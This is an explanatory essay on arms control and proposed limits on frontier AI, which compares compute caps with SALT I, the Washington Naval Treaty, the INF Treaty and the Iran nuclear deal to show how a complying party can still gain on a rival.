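# Can verifiable limits on AI development hold when a compliant party still gains relative capability?

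## What does it mean to obey a limit and still gain on a rival?

In an arms-control agreement, rival states accept limits on the weapons they build, deploy or test. Governments have made such agreements on battleships, nuclear missiles and uranium enrichment, and some researchers and politicians now propose comparable limits on the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Public debate about arms control is usually about cheating, but critics of nuclear deals have long complained that a state can also follow every rule it agreed to and still gain strength relative to its rival.

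How much such a gain matters depends on what arms control is for. In their influential *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined it as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, limit its scope and violence if it came, and reduce the political and economic cost of preparing for it. This definition doesn't require the parties to disarm or be equally strong, so an agreement under which one side gains a little may still succeed if it makes war less likely. But the parties remain potential enemies, and a state that may one day have to fight its treaty partner has reason to watch that partner's capabilities as well as its compliance.

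### Cheating, leaving and permitted gains

An agreement can disappoint a party in several ways, and the remedies differ. A rival may cheat by breaking a term, usually in secret, as when a state hides missiles in a shed that inspectors never visit. The remedy is to find the violation and respond. A rival may also withdraw. Many treaties let a party end its obligations after giving notice, so a party that does this hasn't violated the agreement. Cheating or withdrawal can serve a breakout, a sudden advance past the agreed limits, open or secret, that a party hopes to complete before others can respond.

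A rival may instead gain while staying in the agreement and obeying it. A *permitted gain* is an improvement in one party's relative capability that breaks no term of the agreement. Relative capability means what one party can do compared with its rival. If both sides double their forces, both grow in absolute terms but neither gains on the other. A party can also gain without growing, if something weakens its rival.

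Suppose states A and B agree to keep no more than 100 missile launchers each, and every missile carries one warhead. A then develops a missile that carries three warheads and fits it to all its launchers. A still has 100 launchers, but it now has 300 warheads to B's 100. The United States and the Soviet Union both multiplied their warheads in much the same way under SALT I, their 1972 accord limiting launchers.

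The difference would matter in a war. Suppose a warhead has an 80% chance of destroying the launcher it is aimed at. Before the change, A could fire all its warheads at B's 100 launchers and expect 20 launchers to survive, but A would have no warheads left. After the change, A can aim two warheads at each launcher. The chance that a launcher survives both is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so B would expect to keep four launchers while A held 100 warheads in reserve. A is better off even if B shoots first, because the 20 launchers A would expect to keep now carry 60 warheads instead of 20.

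B can copy the new missile, which returns the ratio to one to one, at 300 warheads each. A permitted gain may therefore be temporary, and its importance depends partly on how long B takes to copy it. It also depends on what B's position is compared with. If A would have built 300 launchers with three warheads each without an agreement, B would have faced 900 warheads, so the agreement left B better off even though A gained under it. A critic who compares B's position with the day of signing and a defender who compares it with a world without the agreement can both be right about the numbers.

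Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether the parties keep the agreed rules. Inspectors in the launcher example would count 100 launchers on each side every year and correctly report that both states complied, both before and after A changed its missiles. They might well notice the extra warheads, but no rule would cover them. Negotiators could add a limit on warheads, and A could then work on accuracy. Verification still helps B because it assures B that A has 100 launchers and not 200. With three warheads per missile, A's gain therefore stops at 300 warheads.

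### How to measure the balance

Anyone who claims that one party has gained needs a measure of the balance, and the common measures can move in opposite directions.

The *visible gap* is the difference in what the two sides can show at a given date, such as their warhead counts or their best AI models' scores on the same test. The *lead in months* is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current position. US President Donald Trump used this kind of measure in September 2026, when he put the American lead over China in AI at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and added that some people say two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He gave no method for the estimate, and any lead in months depends on a guess about the follower's future pace.

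If that pace is steady, the lead equals the gap divided by the pace. Suppose A's best AI model scores 100 points on a test, B's scores 88, and both sides improve by one point a month. The gap is 12 points and the lead is 12 months. If both then speed up to three points a month and the gap widens to 18 points, the lead falls to six months. A has pulled ahead in points, even though B is now fewer months behind.

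Another measure is how long a rival would need to break out. In nuclear deals, *breakout time* is how long a state that decides to break out would need to have enough fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear explosion) for one bomb. The counterpart in an AI pause is *catch-up time*, which is how long a party that secretly resumes development needs to reach its halted rival's level. The *response window* is the catch-up time minus the time it takes to put a response into effect, and someone must find the violation within that window.

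Catch-up time can shrink while both parties' scores stay the same. Suppose A and B both halt with their models at 100 and 88 points. If B could secretly resume and gain one point a month, its catch-up time is 12 months. B then spends two years buying chips to run its existing models and studying how to train better ones, so that it could gain four points a month. Its catch-up time is now three months, though the scores are unchanged and B has violated nothing. If A needs two months to organise a response, its response window has shrunk from ten months to one. Catch-up time is the most important measure for a party that fears surprise, but it is also the hardest to observe because it depends on how fast the rival could improve if it resumed.

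### Frontier AI and compute caps

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Developers train such a model on specialised chips, which adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts its training data well. Further rounds of training then improve its performance on particular kinds of task. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used in all of this training. A common rule of thumb for the main stage is six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data would therefore need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take about 35 days on a hundred thousand chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second.

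A *compute cap* is an agreed upper limit on training compute or on the chips a party may run. Compute is attractive to limit because chips are physical objects, and large numbers of them need conspicuous buildings and a lot of electricity. A cap on chips slows development without forbidding any particular model. With a tenth of the chips, for example, the training run above would take a little under a year instead of five weeks. A cap on training compute forbids any run above the threshold, however long the developer is willing to wait. A pause goes further and halts frontier development altogether.

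The launcher example carries over fairly directly to these caps, with chips in place of launchers and the capability a developer gets from each operation in place of warheads per missile. Researchers call capability per operation *algorithmic efficiency*, and it rises as methods improve. Under a cap of 10²⁶ operations, a party that learns to reach the same capability with half the compute can stay within the limit and still train a model that would have needed 2 × 10²⁶ operations by the old method. The comparison probably understates the difficulty for AI, because an inspector can at least hope to count warheads, whereas a better training method may consist of some code and what a few engineers know.

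### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

No known agreement between the United States and China caps either side's AI capability. During Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. If AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online on their own) from one country broke into infrastructure in the other, each government could use the channel to assure the other that it had not ordered an attack. The channel's usefulness depends heavily on details such as what counts as an incident and who staffs each end, as the investor Stephen Wu pointed out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

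Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, judged that the September arrangements, a dialogue and an incident channel, would not restrain innovation on either side or change the underlying balance of AI power. She also noted that they come without enforcement or verification. She therefore declined to call them arms control and classed them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. Schelling and Halperin's broader definition of arms control might still include an incident channel, since it is a form of cooperation that could make war less likely. Under either definition, the September arrangements set no limit that a party could obey while gaining on a rival.

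The November diplomacy did not produce a defined limit. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Beijing's account of the talks promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not explain what these would contain, when negotiators would draft them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two governments set the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

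The topics that commentators proposed for the dialogue concern safety practice. *中美11月人工智能對話谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed a shared grading of AI risks, wider participation in the talks, and rules on which incidents a country must report, how quickly, and what follows if it fails to. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggested discussing what developers must do before they release a system. A duty to report incidents could in principle become a verified rule, but a state could follow it faithfully and keep training larger models.

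Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described something closer to a rule. After the Shenzhen meeting, he said that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement after the talks included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for "super intelligence", is Trump's preferred name for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

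Even a written and monitored version would allow such gains, because it would restrict one use of AI, not the systems' capability. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions and act faster than its adversaries. Any force could comply by keeping a person at the final step and still gain speed on a rival by using AI to shorten earlier steps, such as sorting intelligence and proposing targets.

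Both governments also compete outside these arrangements. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen talks, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, The Straits Times reported. It also reported that Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead. Such export controls can improve America's relative capability by slowing China, without breaching the September arrangements. Cui Fan, a professor at China's University of International Business and Economics, described American policy as a model in which the two countries manage risks together while the United States keeps its advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Trump had made a similar point in September, saying, "When you're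 leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News.

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP, in remarks carried by The Straits Times, that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A US–China compute cap is still a proposal, so evidence on how states gain under limits they actually obey has to come from older agreements.

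## How have states gained while keeping nuclear and naval treaties?

SALT I is the real agreement closest to the launcher example, and historians can now compare American fears about it with Soviet documents. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks began in November 1969 and led in May 1972 to a treaty on missile defences and a five-year Interim Agreement that froze launchers for offensive missiles. The Interim Agreement limited the United States to 1,054 silos for land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and the Soviet Union to 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. It also limited submarine launch tubes to 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union.

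The Soviet Union could therefore have 804 more launchers. The Nixon administration accepted this because the United States led in warheads and accuracy, according to *SALT II*, a chapter of the U.S. Department of Defense's official history. The United States also had a strong bomber force, which the agreement didn't limit.

The agreement also didn't limit warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' text of the *Interim Agreement* (1972) lets each side modernise and replace its missiles. Each government checked the other with its own satellites and similar means, which could count silos but not the warheads inside a closed missile. Meanwhile, engineers on both sides were fitting missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, known as MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles). By 1975 half of America's land-based missiles would carry three warheads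 each, according to Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente*. The Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVed missile in 1974.

The table below gives the number of strategic warheads on each side, from a document hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The figures appear to be Pentagon estimates, and the document's own totals are higher for both countries.

| Date | United States | Soviet Union | US warheads per Soviet warhead |
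|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1972 | 5,700 | 2,500 | 2.3 |
| Mid-1975 | 8,500 | 2,500 | 3.4 |
| September 1977 | 8,400 | 3,300 | 2.5 |
| January 1979 | 9,200 | 5,000 | 1.8 |

The United States increased its lead from 3,200 warheads to 6,000 in three years without breaking the 1972 agreement. The Soviet Union then began to catch up, also lawfully. By January 1979, after the agreement's five-year term had ended, the American lead was 4,200 warheads. The United States had therefore gained since 1972 as measured by the difference in warheads, but lost as measured by the ratio.

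### Throw-weight and the demand for equality

American critics worried most about land-based missiles, where the Soviet gain was largest. By 1978–79 the Soviet Union had almost 500 multiple-warhead ICBMs, which carried more than 3,000 warheads in total, according to Soviet archival evidence in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008). The American ICBM force had about 2,200 warheads.

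Soviet missiles also had more *throw-weight*, the payload a missile can carry, than American ones, so they could carry more or larger warheads. The new SS-17 and SS-19 had twice the throw-weight of the SS-11 they replaced, and the largest Soviet missiles could lift about eight times as much as the American Minuteman III, according to the U.S. Department of Defense history. SALT I forbade both sides from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the negotiators never agreed on what "heavy" meant. On the day of signing, the American delegation announced its own definition and said it expected Moscow to take account of it. The statement didn't bind the Soviet Union, which planned to put the SS-19 into SS-11 silos.

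James Schlesinger, then US defence secretary, warned colleagues in 1974 that once these missiles became accurate, a Soviet strike could leave just 100 of America's 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, replied that American submarines and bombers would survive and could still retaliate. Schlesinger's department believed that the United States could deter an attack, but it feared losing the land-based missiles, which it wanted for limited strikes because crews could retarget them quickly.

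Both men were arguing from estimates that depend heavily on missile accuracy. Analysts measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half of a missile's warheads land. If R is the distance at which a warhead destroys a silo, the silo's chance of surviving one warhead is about 0.5 raised to the power (R/CEP)². Suppose a warhead with a CEP of 250 metres has a 70% chance of destroying a silo. Two such warheads per silo would leave 90 out of 1,000 silos standing. With a CEP of 375 metres, the same warhead has only a 41% chance, and two per silo would leave about 340 standing.

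These two distances roughly match the American estimates and the Soviet test results. American intelligence put the CEP of the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s at 220 to 280 metres, while Soviet planners put it at 350 to 400 metres based on flight tests. Podvig calculated that the Soviet force was barely as able to destroy silos in 1991 as American intelligence had believed it was a decade earlier. The Soviet Union had gained thousands of warheads under the agreement, but the agreement's critics badly overestimated what those warheads could do.

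The unequal launcher ceilings drew objections in Congress from the start. Senator Henry Jackson attached an amendment to the *Congressional Joint Resolution on the Interim Agreement* (1973), the September 1972 law approving the deal. He asked that any future treaty not hold the United States to lower levels of strategic forces than the Soviet Union. His demand was easy to explain and check, but it covered only part of the balance. Moscow had been allowed more launchers partly because Washington had more warheads and better technology, so equal launcher ceilings would remove that compensation and leave the American advantages in place.

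Kissinger thought the difference in launchers mattered mainly in domestic politics. In October 1974 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, offered ceilings of 2,400 Soviet and 2,200 American launchers, justifying the difference by pointing to British and French submarines. Kissinger advised President Gerald Ford that the extra 200 gave Moscow no meaningful strategic advantage, but he recommended pressing for equality because of the political reaction Ford might face. At Vladivostok that November, Brezhnev agreed to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers for each side, of which 1,320 could be missiles with MIRVs, as Ford announced in remarks published by the Ford Library (1974).

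The Vladivostok agreement set the first numerical limit on MIRVed missiles, so the two sides needed a way to count them. Satellites could identify a missile's type but not whether it carried MIRVs. The American solution was to count every missile of a type as MIRVed once the other side had tested that type with MIRVs. The agreement did not limit throw-weight, but even Schlesinger was fairly satisfied. He told Ford that it did not allow the Soviets to "outclass us", because it left the United States free to build a larger missile of its own, a new bomber and the Trident submarine.

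The two governments included the equal ceilings in SALT II, which they signed in June 1979. The Soviet Union declared at the time that 608 of its 1,398 ICBM launchers held MIRVed missiles, up from none in 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists (1979). Some opponents still argued that the treaty failed Jackson's test, as a debate in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The United States and SALT* (1979) shows. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and the United States never ratified SALT II but kept to its limits until 1986, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

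### What would the Soviet Union have built anyway?

Defenders of SALT I could reply to its critics that the United States gave up very little to stop a Soviet build-up it wasn't matching. During the talks, the Soviet Union increased its ICBMs from about 1,000 to about 1,500 and was adding some 200 a year, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. The number of American launchers had not changed since 1967. Five more years at the Soviet pace would have added another 1,000 silos, each of which could later have held a MIRVed missile.

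But the build-up might have slowed without a treaty. In 1974, American intelligence projected between about 7,000 and 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. The plans Podvig found in the archives called for 6,200 to 6,500 by the early 1980s, with no further growth. He concluded that internal factors, especially the cost of converting silos, limited the programme, and that arms control had not necessarily done so. If he is right, SALT I saved the United States less than the straight-line projection suggests.

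The archives don't fully settle the matter, however. Soviet leaders debated and made these plans between the late 1960s and the early 1970s, and the talks opened in 1969. Some of the planners may already have expected a freeze on launchers and put their money into warheads for that reason. The plans are therefore imperfect evidence of what the Soviet Union would have done without the talks.

Governments that have just signed a deal also have a reason to make the alternative look bad. Ford said the Vladivostok ceilings were well below the forces that both sides would otherwise have been expected to build. But Kissinger had told him a few weeks earlier that the American programme came to 1,976 launchers, including the planned Trident missiles and B-1 bombers. That was more than 400 below the ceiling, so Ford's claim was doubtful for American launchers. It may well have been right about Soviet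 forces, because the limit was tighter for the Soviet Union, which had about 2,500 launchers when the SALT II talks began.

Critics had the easier comparison to make because they could point to existing warheads, while defenders had to point to silos that might have been dug without a treaty. The defenders could still be right, but estimates of what a treaty achieved should usually be given as a range.

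### Battleships, cruisers and Japan

Under SALT I, the parties competed by improving the weapons they had limited, but after the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 they competed in a different class of ship. The treaty limited the total tonnage of capital ships, mainly battleships, to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Japan could thus have six tons for every ten American tons. It had wanted seven, but American codebreakers were reading its delegation's telegrams and knew the lowest figure it would accept, according to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*.

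The treaty limited cruisers, the smaller ships that protected trade and scouted for the battle fleet, to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but it didn't limit their number. Navies soon competed to build cruisers of exactly that size. Britain wanted about seventy cruisers to police its empire and was legally free to have them, but its rivals were building the new large type and it couldn't afford seventy of those, according to the blog Weapons and Warfare.

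Britain tried to lower the size limits at a conference in Geneva in 1927. The conference failed and brought Anglo-American relations to their lowest point of the period, according to Hall's (1982) thesis on naval limitation. The three largest naval powers then agreed in London in 1930 to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well. The United States and Britain could each build up to 150,000 tons of destroyers, according to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*. France and Italy did not accept these limits. The other three had taken eight years to close a gap that was visible in the treaty's text from the beginning.

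Japan's main gain came from another clause, in which the United States, Britain and Japan promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. This made it harder for the American and British fleets to fight near Japan. Japan's lower ratio could also matter less in the Pacific, because the United States had coasts on two oceans. If the United States kept two fifths of its permitted battleship tonnage in the Atlantic, it would have 315,000 tons left to face Japan, equal to Japan's whole allowance. This is only an illustration, since a government could move ships between oceans in a crisis, but it shows how a party with an inferior ratio could still be strong in the region it cared about.

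Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, defended the limits. He recognised that they would also shrink the American fleet that Japan had to face, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The United States had far more industry and could have won a building race, though nobody can say how much of it Congress would have funded. Japan could therefore be better off with a fleet three fifths the size of a limited American fleet than with a smaller fraction of an unlimited one.

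Other Japanese naval officers never accepted the ratio. By the 1930s their view had prevailed, and Japan demanded the right to a fleet as large as the American one. In December 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits ended two years later. Japan therefore left mainly because it objected to the inferior rank it had accepted in 1922, rather than because a rival had gained through ships the treaty did not limit.

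### The INF Treaty and China

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries eliminated 2,692 missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month* (2019). They could still launch missiles of the same range from ships and aircraft, and the treaty did not limit China.

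From the mid-1990s China built the world's largest force of ground-launched missiles. The National Interest's *China's Missiles Are a Dumb Reason for America to Quit the INF* cites a US congressional commission's finding that China had more than 2,000 of them, about 95% of which would have violated the INF Treaty if China had been a party. Fox News' *Adm. Harris* reported that Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Senator Tom Cotton in 2017 that he had no such missiles.

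China wasn't a party to the INF Treaty, so its build-up wasn't strictly a permitted gain. The effect for the United States was similar, and in one way worse. SALT I had let it answer each new Soviet missile with one of its own, but the INF Treaty barred it from answering China's ground-launched missiles with missiles of the same kind.

China was free to build these missiles with or without the treaty, so the treaty's defenders couldn't claim that it had restrained Beijing. They argued instead that the United States had lost little. Gregory Kulacki, a China specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, pointed out that the American nuclear arsenal was more than ten times the size of China's. He added that Chinese strategists already believed the United States was stronger in conventional forces. Scholars at the Carnegie Endowment (2019) argued that the United States didn't need the banned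 missiles and that trying to deploy them would damage its relations with allies in Europe and East Asia. Ground-launched missiles must be based within range of their targets, so the right to build them is worth less to the United States if no ally will host them.

The treaty's defenders argued that it restrained Russia, which had inherited the Soviet obligations. Steven Pifer, a former American diplomat, told the House Armed Services Committee (2014) that withdrawal would free Russia from any legal duty to observe the limits and bring the United States no apparent advantage. By then, however, evidence was growing that Russia was already violating the treaty. The United States concluded in 2014 that Russia had developed a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, and later accused it of deploying the weapon. Russia denied the charge and said that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could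 hold banned cruise missiles.

This charge was about cheating, whereas the American complaint about China was that the treaty did not include it. Russia could have destroyed every 9M729 without resolving the complaint about China, and it would still have been in breach if China had joined.

President Trump used both arguments when he announced in October 2018 that he would leave the treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019). The formal case rested on Russia alone. When the withdrawal took effect on 2 August 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said, "Russia is solely responsible for the treaty's demise" (Bugos, 2019, *Completes INF Treaty Withdrawal*). Official statements are weak evidence of motive, since a breach is much easier to defend publicly as a reason for leaving than the actions of a country that never signed. The timing doesn't show which motive mattered more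 either, because the United States had stayed in the treaty for five years after it found the Russian violation and for much longer after China began its build-up.

The United States had also prepared for the treaty's end while obeying it. In 2017 the Pentagon began treaty-compliant research and development, according to the U.S. Department of Defense (2019), and the first missile tests were due the month the treaty lapsed. This work shortened the time the country would need to field a banned weapon.

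### Which gains ended agreements?

No party in these cases clearly left a treaty because another party had gained while complying. The INF Treaty comes closest, but Russia's violation makes it impossible to say whether China's build-up alone would have led the United States to withdraw.

The parties seem to have tolerated gains when they could respond to them. The United States accepted Soviet MIRVs because it had MIRVs first and could keep improving its own forces. Britain accepted the cruiser competition while it sought new limits, and it eventually got some. The United States had fewer options against China because the INF Treaty stopped it from building similar missiles, and Beijing had little reason to join a treaty that would have required it to destroy most of its land-based missile force.

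Even so, tolerating a rival's gains caused political problems. The launcher gap in SALT I became a standard argument against the agreement, and American negotiators spent two years seeking an equality that Kissinger considered militarily unimportant. Opponents were still using Jackson's test in 1979. It is hard to say how much this contributed to the failure of SALT II, because the invasion of Afghanistan stopped ratification before the Senate voted.

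These three cases are too few to show how often permitted gains end agreements, and they are well known partly because people complained about them. Choosing them leaves out treaties under which nobody gained enough to object, as well as treaties that governments refused to sign because they feared such gains. Adding even one case, such as the Iran nuclear deal, could change the pattern. The United States left that deal in 2018 while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

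## Did critics of the Iran nuclear deal show that compliance can be enough to gain?

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to restrict its nuclear programme for a period of years in return for relief from economic sanctions. The other six countries accepted no limits on their own forces under the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). A gain permitted by the deal would therefore appear as a shorter Iranian breakout time, not as a change in the ratio of warheads or ships. The gain would matter if Iran's opponents needed longer than the shortened breakout time to notice a breakout and stop it.

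Iran's most likely route to a bomb was enriched uranium. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains an explosion. Centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium in gas form, and engineers link them into groups called cascades. Power reactors typically run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while a bomb uses about 90%.

The table below lists the main limits on enrichment in *Annex I*, the deal's technical annex, which the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) hosts. The period for each limit began on 16 January 2016, when the deal took effect. The last column shows when each limit would have ended if the deal had run its course.

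| Limit or duty | Length | Scheduled end |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium, all of the first-generation IR-1 type | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Tests with uranium on only four advanced types, in small numbers | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67% | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Stockpile of no more than 300 kg of uranium gas at up to 3.67% | 15 years | January 2031 |
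| Enrichment only at Natanz, and none at the Fordow plant | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Monitoring of key centrifuge parts | 20 years | January 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | January 2041 |
| Ban on specified work towards a nuclear explosive | No end date | None |

The annex also closed the plutonium route for 15 years by requiring Iran to rebuild its Arak reactor to a safer design and forbidding it to extract plutonium from spent fuel.

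The negotiators wrote part of the country's later gain into the deal, with dates and quantities, by letting Iran keep working on better centrifuges throughout. In the early years Iran could test its IR-6 and IR-8 models singly and in small cascades, and after eight and a half years it could test up to 30 of each. It had to mix the enriched and depleted gas back together afterwards, so the tests gave it data but no enriched uranium. From the end of year 8 it could build up to 200 of each model a year without rotors, the parts that spin. After year 10 it could build complete machines at the same rate.

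### How the terms set breakout time

Breakout time depends on how much enrichment work remains and how fast a country can do it:

breakout time = work remaining ÷ (number of centrifuges × work per centrifuge per year)

Engineers measure the effort of separating isotopes in separative work units (SWU). The deal's centrifuge limits restricted how fast Iran could enrich uranium, while its limits on the stockpile and enrichment level kept Iran far from weapons-grade material in terms of the work remaining.

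The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, treats 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, as roughly enough for one bomb. Iran's 300 kg of gas would have contained about 203 kg of uranium. Enriching all of it to 90% would have yielded nearly 7 kg, a quarter of the amount needed for a bomb, and Iran would have had to make the rest from natural uranium. By the standard enrichment formula, producing all 28 kg would have taken about 4,400 SWU, assuming the waste from the natural uranium contained 0.3% uranium-235.

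Alabama Public Radio (2015) reported a general consensus that Iran's breakout time was two to three months before the deal and would be about a year under it. A one-year breakout with 5,060 centrifuges implies that each does about 0.87 SWU a year. These figures also fit the shorter estimate from before the deal. The deal cut Iran's installed centrifuges by about two thirds, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2015). Having three times as many centrifuges before the deal would shorten breakout from twelve months to four, and Iran's larger stockpile of enriched uranium would shorten it further.

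Better centrifuges shorten breakout time, just as more centrifuges do. If an advanced machine did five times the work of an IR-1, replacing all 5,060 IR-1s would cut breakout time from twelve months to 2.4. Limits on production would have kept Iran from doing this at once, so the next table uses the permitted rates. It assumes that Iran builds as many machines as allowed, later fits rotors to the first 800, and runs all of them alongside its IR-1s.

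| Point in the deal | Advanced centrifuges running | Total, counted in IR-1s | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of year 10 | 0 | 5,060 | 12 months |
| End of year 13 | 2,000 | 15,060 | 4 months |
| End of year 15 | 2,800 | 19,060 | 3.2 months |
| After year 15, with a larger stockpile | 2,800 | 19,060 | about 1 month |

The last row shows what would happen once the stockpile limit ended. With about 1,240 kg of uranium gas enriched to 3.67%, roughly four times the old limit, Iran would already have done two thirds of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. It would not need to enrich anything above the level of reactor fuel until it broke out.

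These figures are only illustrative. The annex also required Iran to submit a long-term enrichment plan to the IAEA and keep to it, which might have slowed its growth in capacity. New centrifuges can fail, and rearranging cascades for a real breakout would take time. Even so, after year 10 Iran could have shortened its breakout time considerably while passing every inspection.

### The case against the deal

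Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the US Congress on 3 March 2015, four months before the final text, that Iran could get the bomb by keeping the deal, because nearly all the restrictions would expire in about a decade (Talking Points Memo's *TRANSCRIPT* (2015)). He also warned that Iran would cheat, but he considered that the lesser danger. He said Iran's leader wanted 190,000 centrifuges and that Iran could then make the fuel for a whole arsenal within weeks, with full international legitimacy.

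The arithmetic behind the "weeks" is sound. With the output of 190,000 IR-1s and plenty of low-enriched uranium, Iran could make enough material for a bomb about every three days. The timing is more doubtful, because that output would take 38,000 of the advanced machines in the example above, and at 400 a year Iran would need 95 years to build them. To do it faster, Iran would have had to expand its factories enormously after the limits ended, and other governments would probably have noticed.

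A more modest version of the argument is harder to answer. Iran needed only enough centrifuges to break out before anyone could react, not 190,000. Under the deal it could perfect the machines for ten years and then install them, by which time it would also have had years of trade and oil income. According to the full text hosted by NTI, the other parties had promised not to bring back the lifted sanctions in another form, such as discriminatory regulations. Every clean inspection report would have strengthened Iran's claim to be treated like any other country with a civilian nuclear programme. Finding violations, the usual remedy for a weak agreement, would not have been possible because Iran would have been complying.

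President Barack Obama conceded much of the factual basis for this criticism. In an April 2015 radio interview, he said a "more relevant fear" was that in years 13 to 15 Iran would have advanced centrifuges, and breakout times "would have shrunk almost down to zero" (Iran Watch's *President Obama's NPR Interview on the Iran Nuclear Framework*). BTPM (2015) reported that Republicans, including House Speaker John Boehner, cited the remark as a sign of the plan's weakness.

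The State Department's spokeswoman, Marie Harf, said that Obama had been referring to a world without a deal, according to The Times of Israel's *Washington walks back ‘near-zero’ Iran breakout time comment*. This is hard to reconcile with the interview, in which he had just been explaining how the deal's 300 kg limit would work. When he was asked again in August what would happen after 15 years, he said that breakout time "shrinks back down to roughly where it is now", which he put at "a matter of months" (TheBlaze (2015)). His two estimates differ, but so do the last rows of the table above, depending on how much enriched uranium Iran keeps. In both interviews he accepted that the deal's protection would weaken over time.

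### What defenders replied

Some of Iran's duties had no end date. Under the annex, Iran would apply the Additional Protocol and seek its parliament's approval to make this permanent. The protocol gives the IAEA more information and access to places a country hasn't declared. Iran would also have to tell the agency about any new nuclear plant as soon as it decided to build one. Defenders could therefore say that inspections would continue after the restrictions expired.

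This answer is strongest against a secret programme. Inspectors can't lengthen a breakout, but they can make sure others learn of it early, and the value of that warning depends on how long the breakout takes. If the IAEA suspected an undeclared site, the annex allowed up to 14 days for talks with Iran, seven for the other parties to decide, and three for Iran to comply. That 24-day delay would hardly matter if breakout took a year, but if it took 32 days, as in the last row of the table, opponents would have about a week left. At Natanz, inspectors could ask for access every day, but that right was also due to end after 15 years.

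Obama defended the deal mainly by pointing to the time it gained. He told NPR that the United States would be assured of at least a year's warning for 13 to 15 years, BTPM reported. In an interview the day before Netanyahu's speech, he had said that a one-year breakout time would ensure that the United States could take military action to stop Iran, according to remarks collected by USIP, a US government-funded peace institute. The United States could also use those years to improve its intelligence and weapons, and to try to negotiate an extension before the limits ended.

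He also distinguished theoretical from practical breakout times. A country with enough uranium for one bomb still has to build a weapon, test it and make it small enough for a missile. These steps give opponents more warning than any breakout figure suggests, so a short breakout time is, if anything, less dangerous than it sounds. But the extra warning is the same in year 1 and year 15, so it doesn't show that the gain was harmless.

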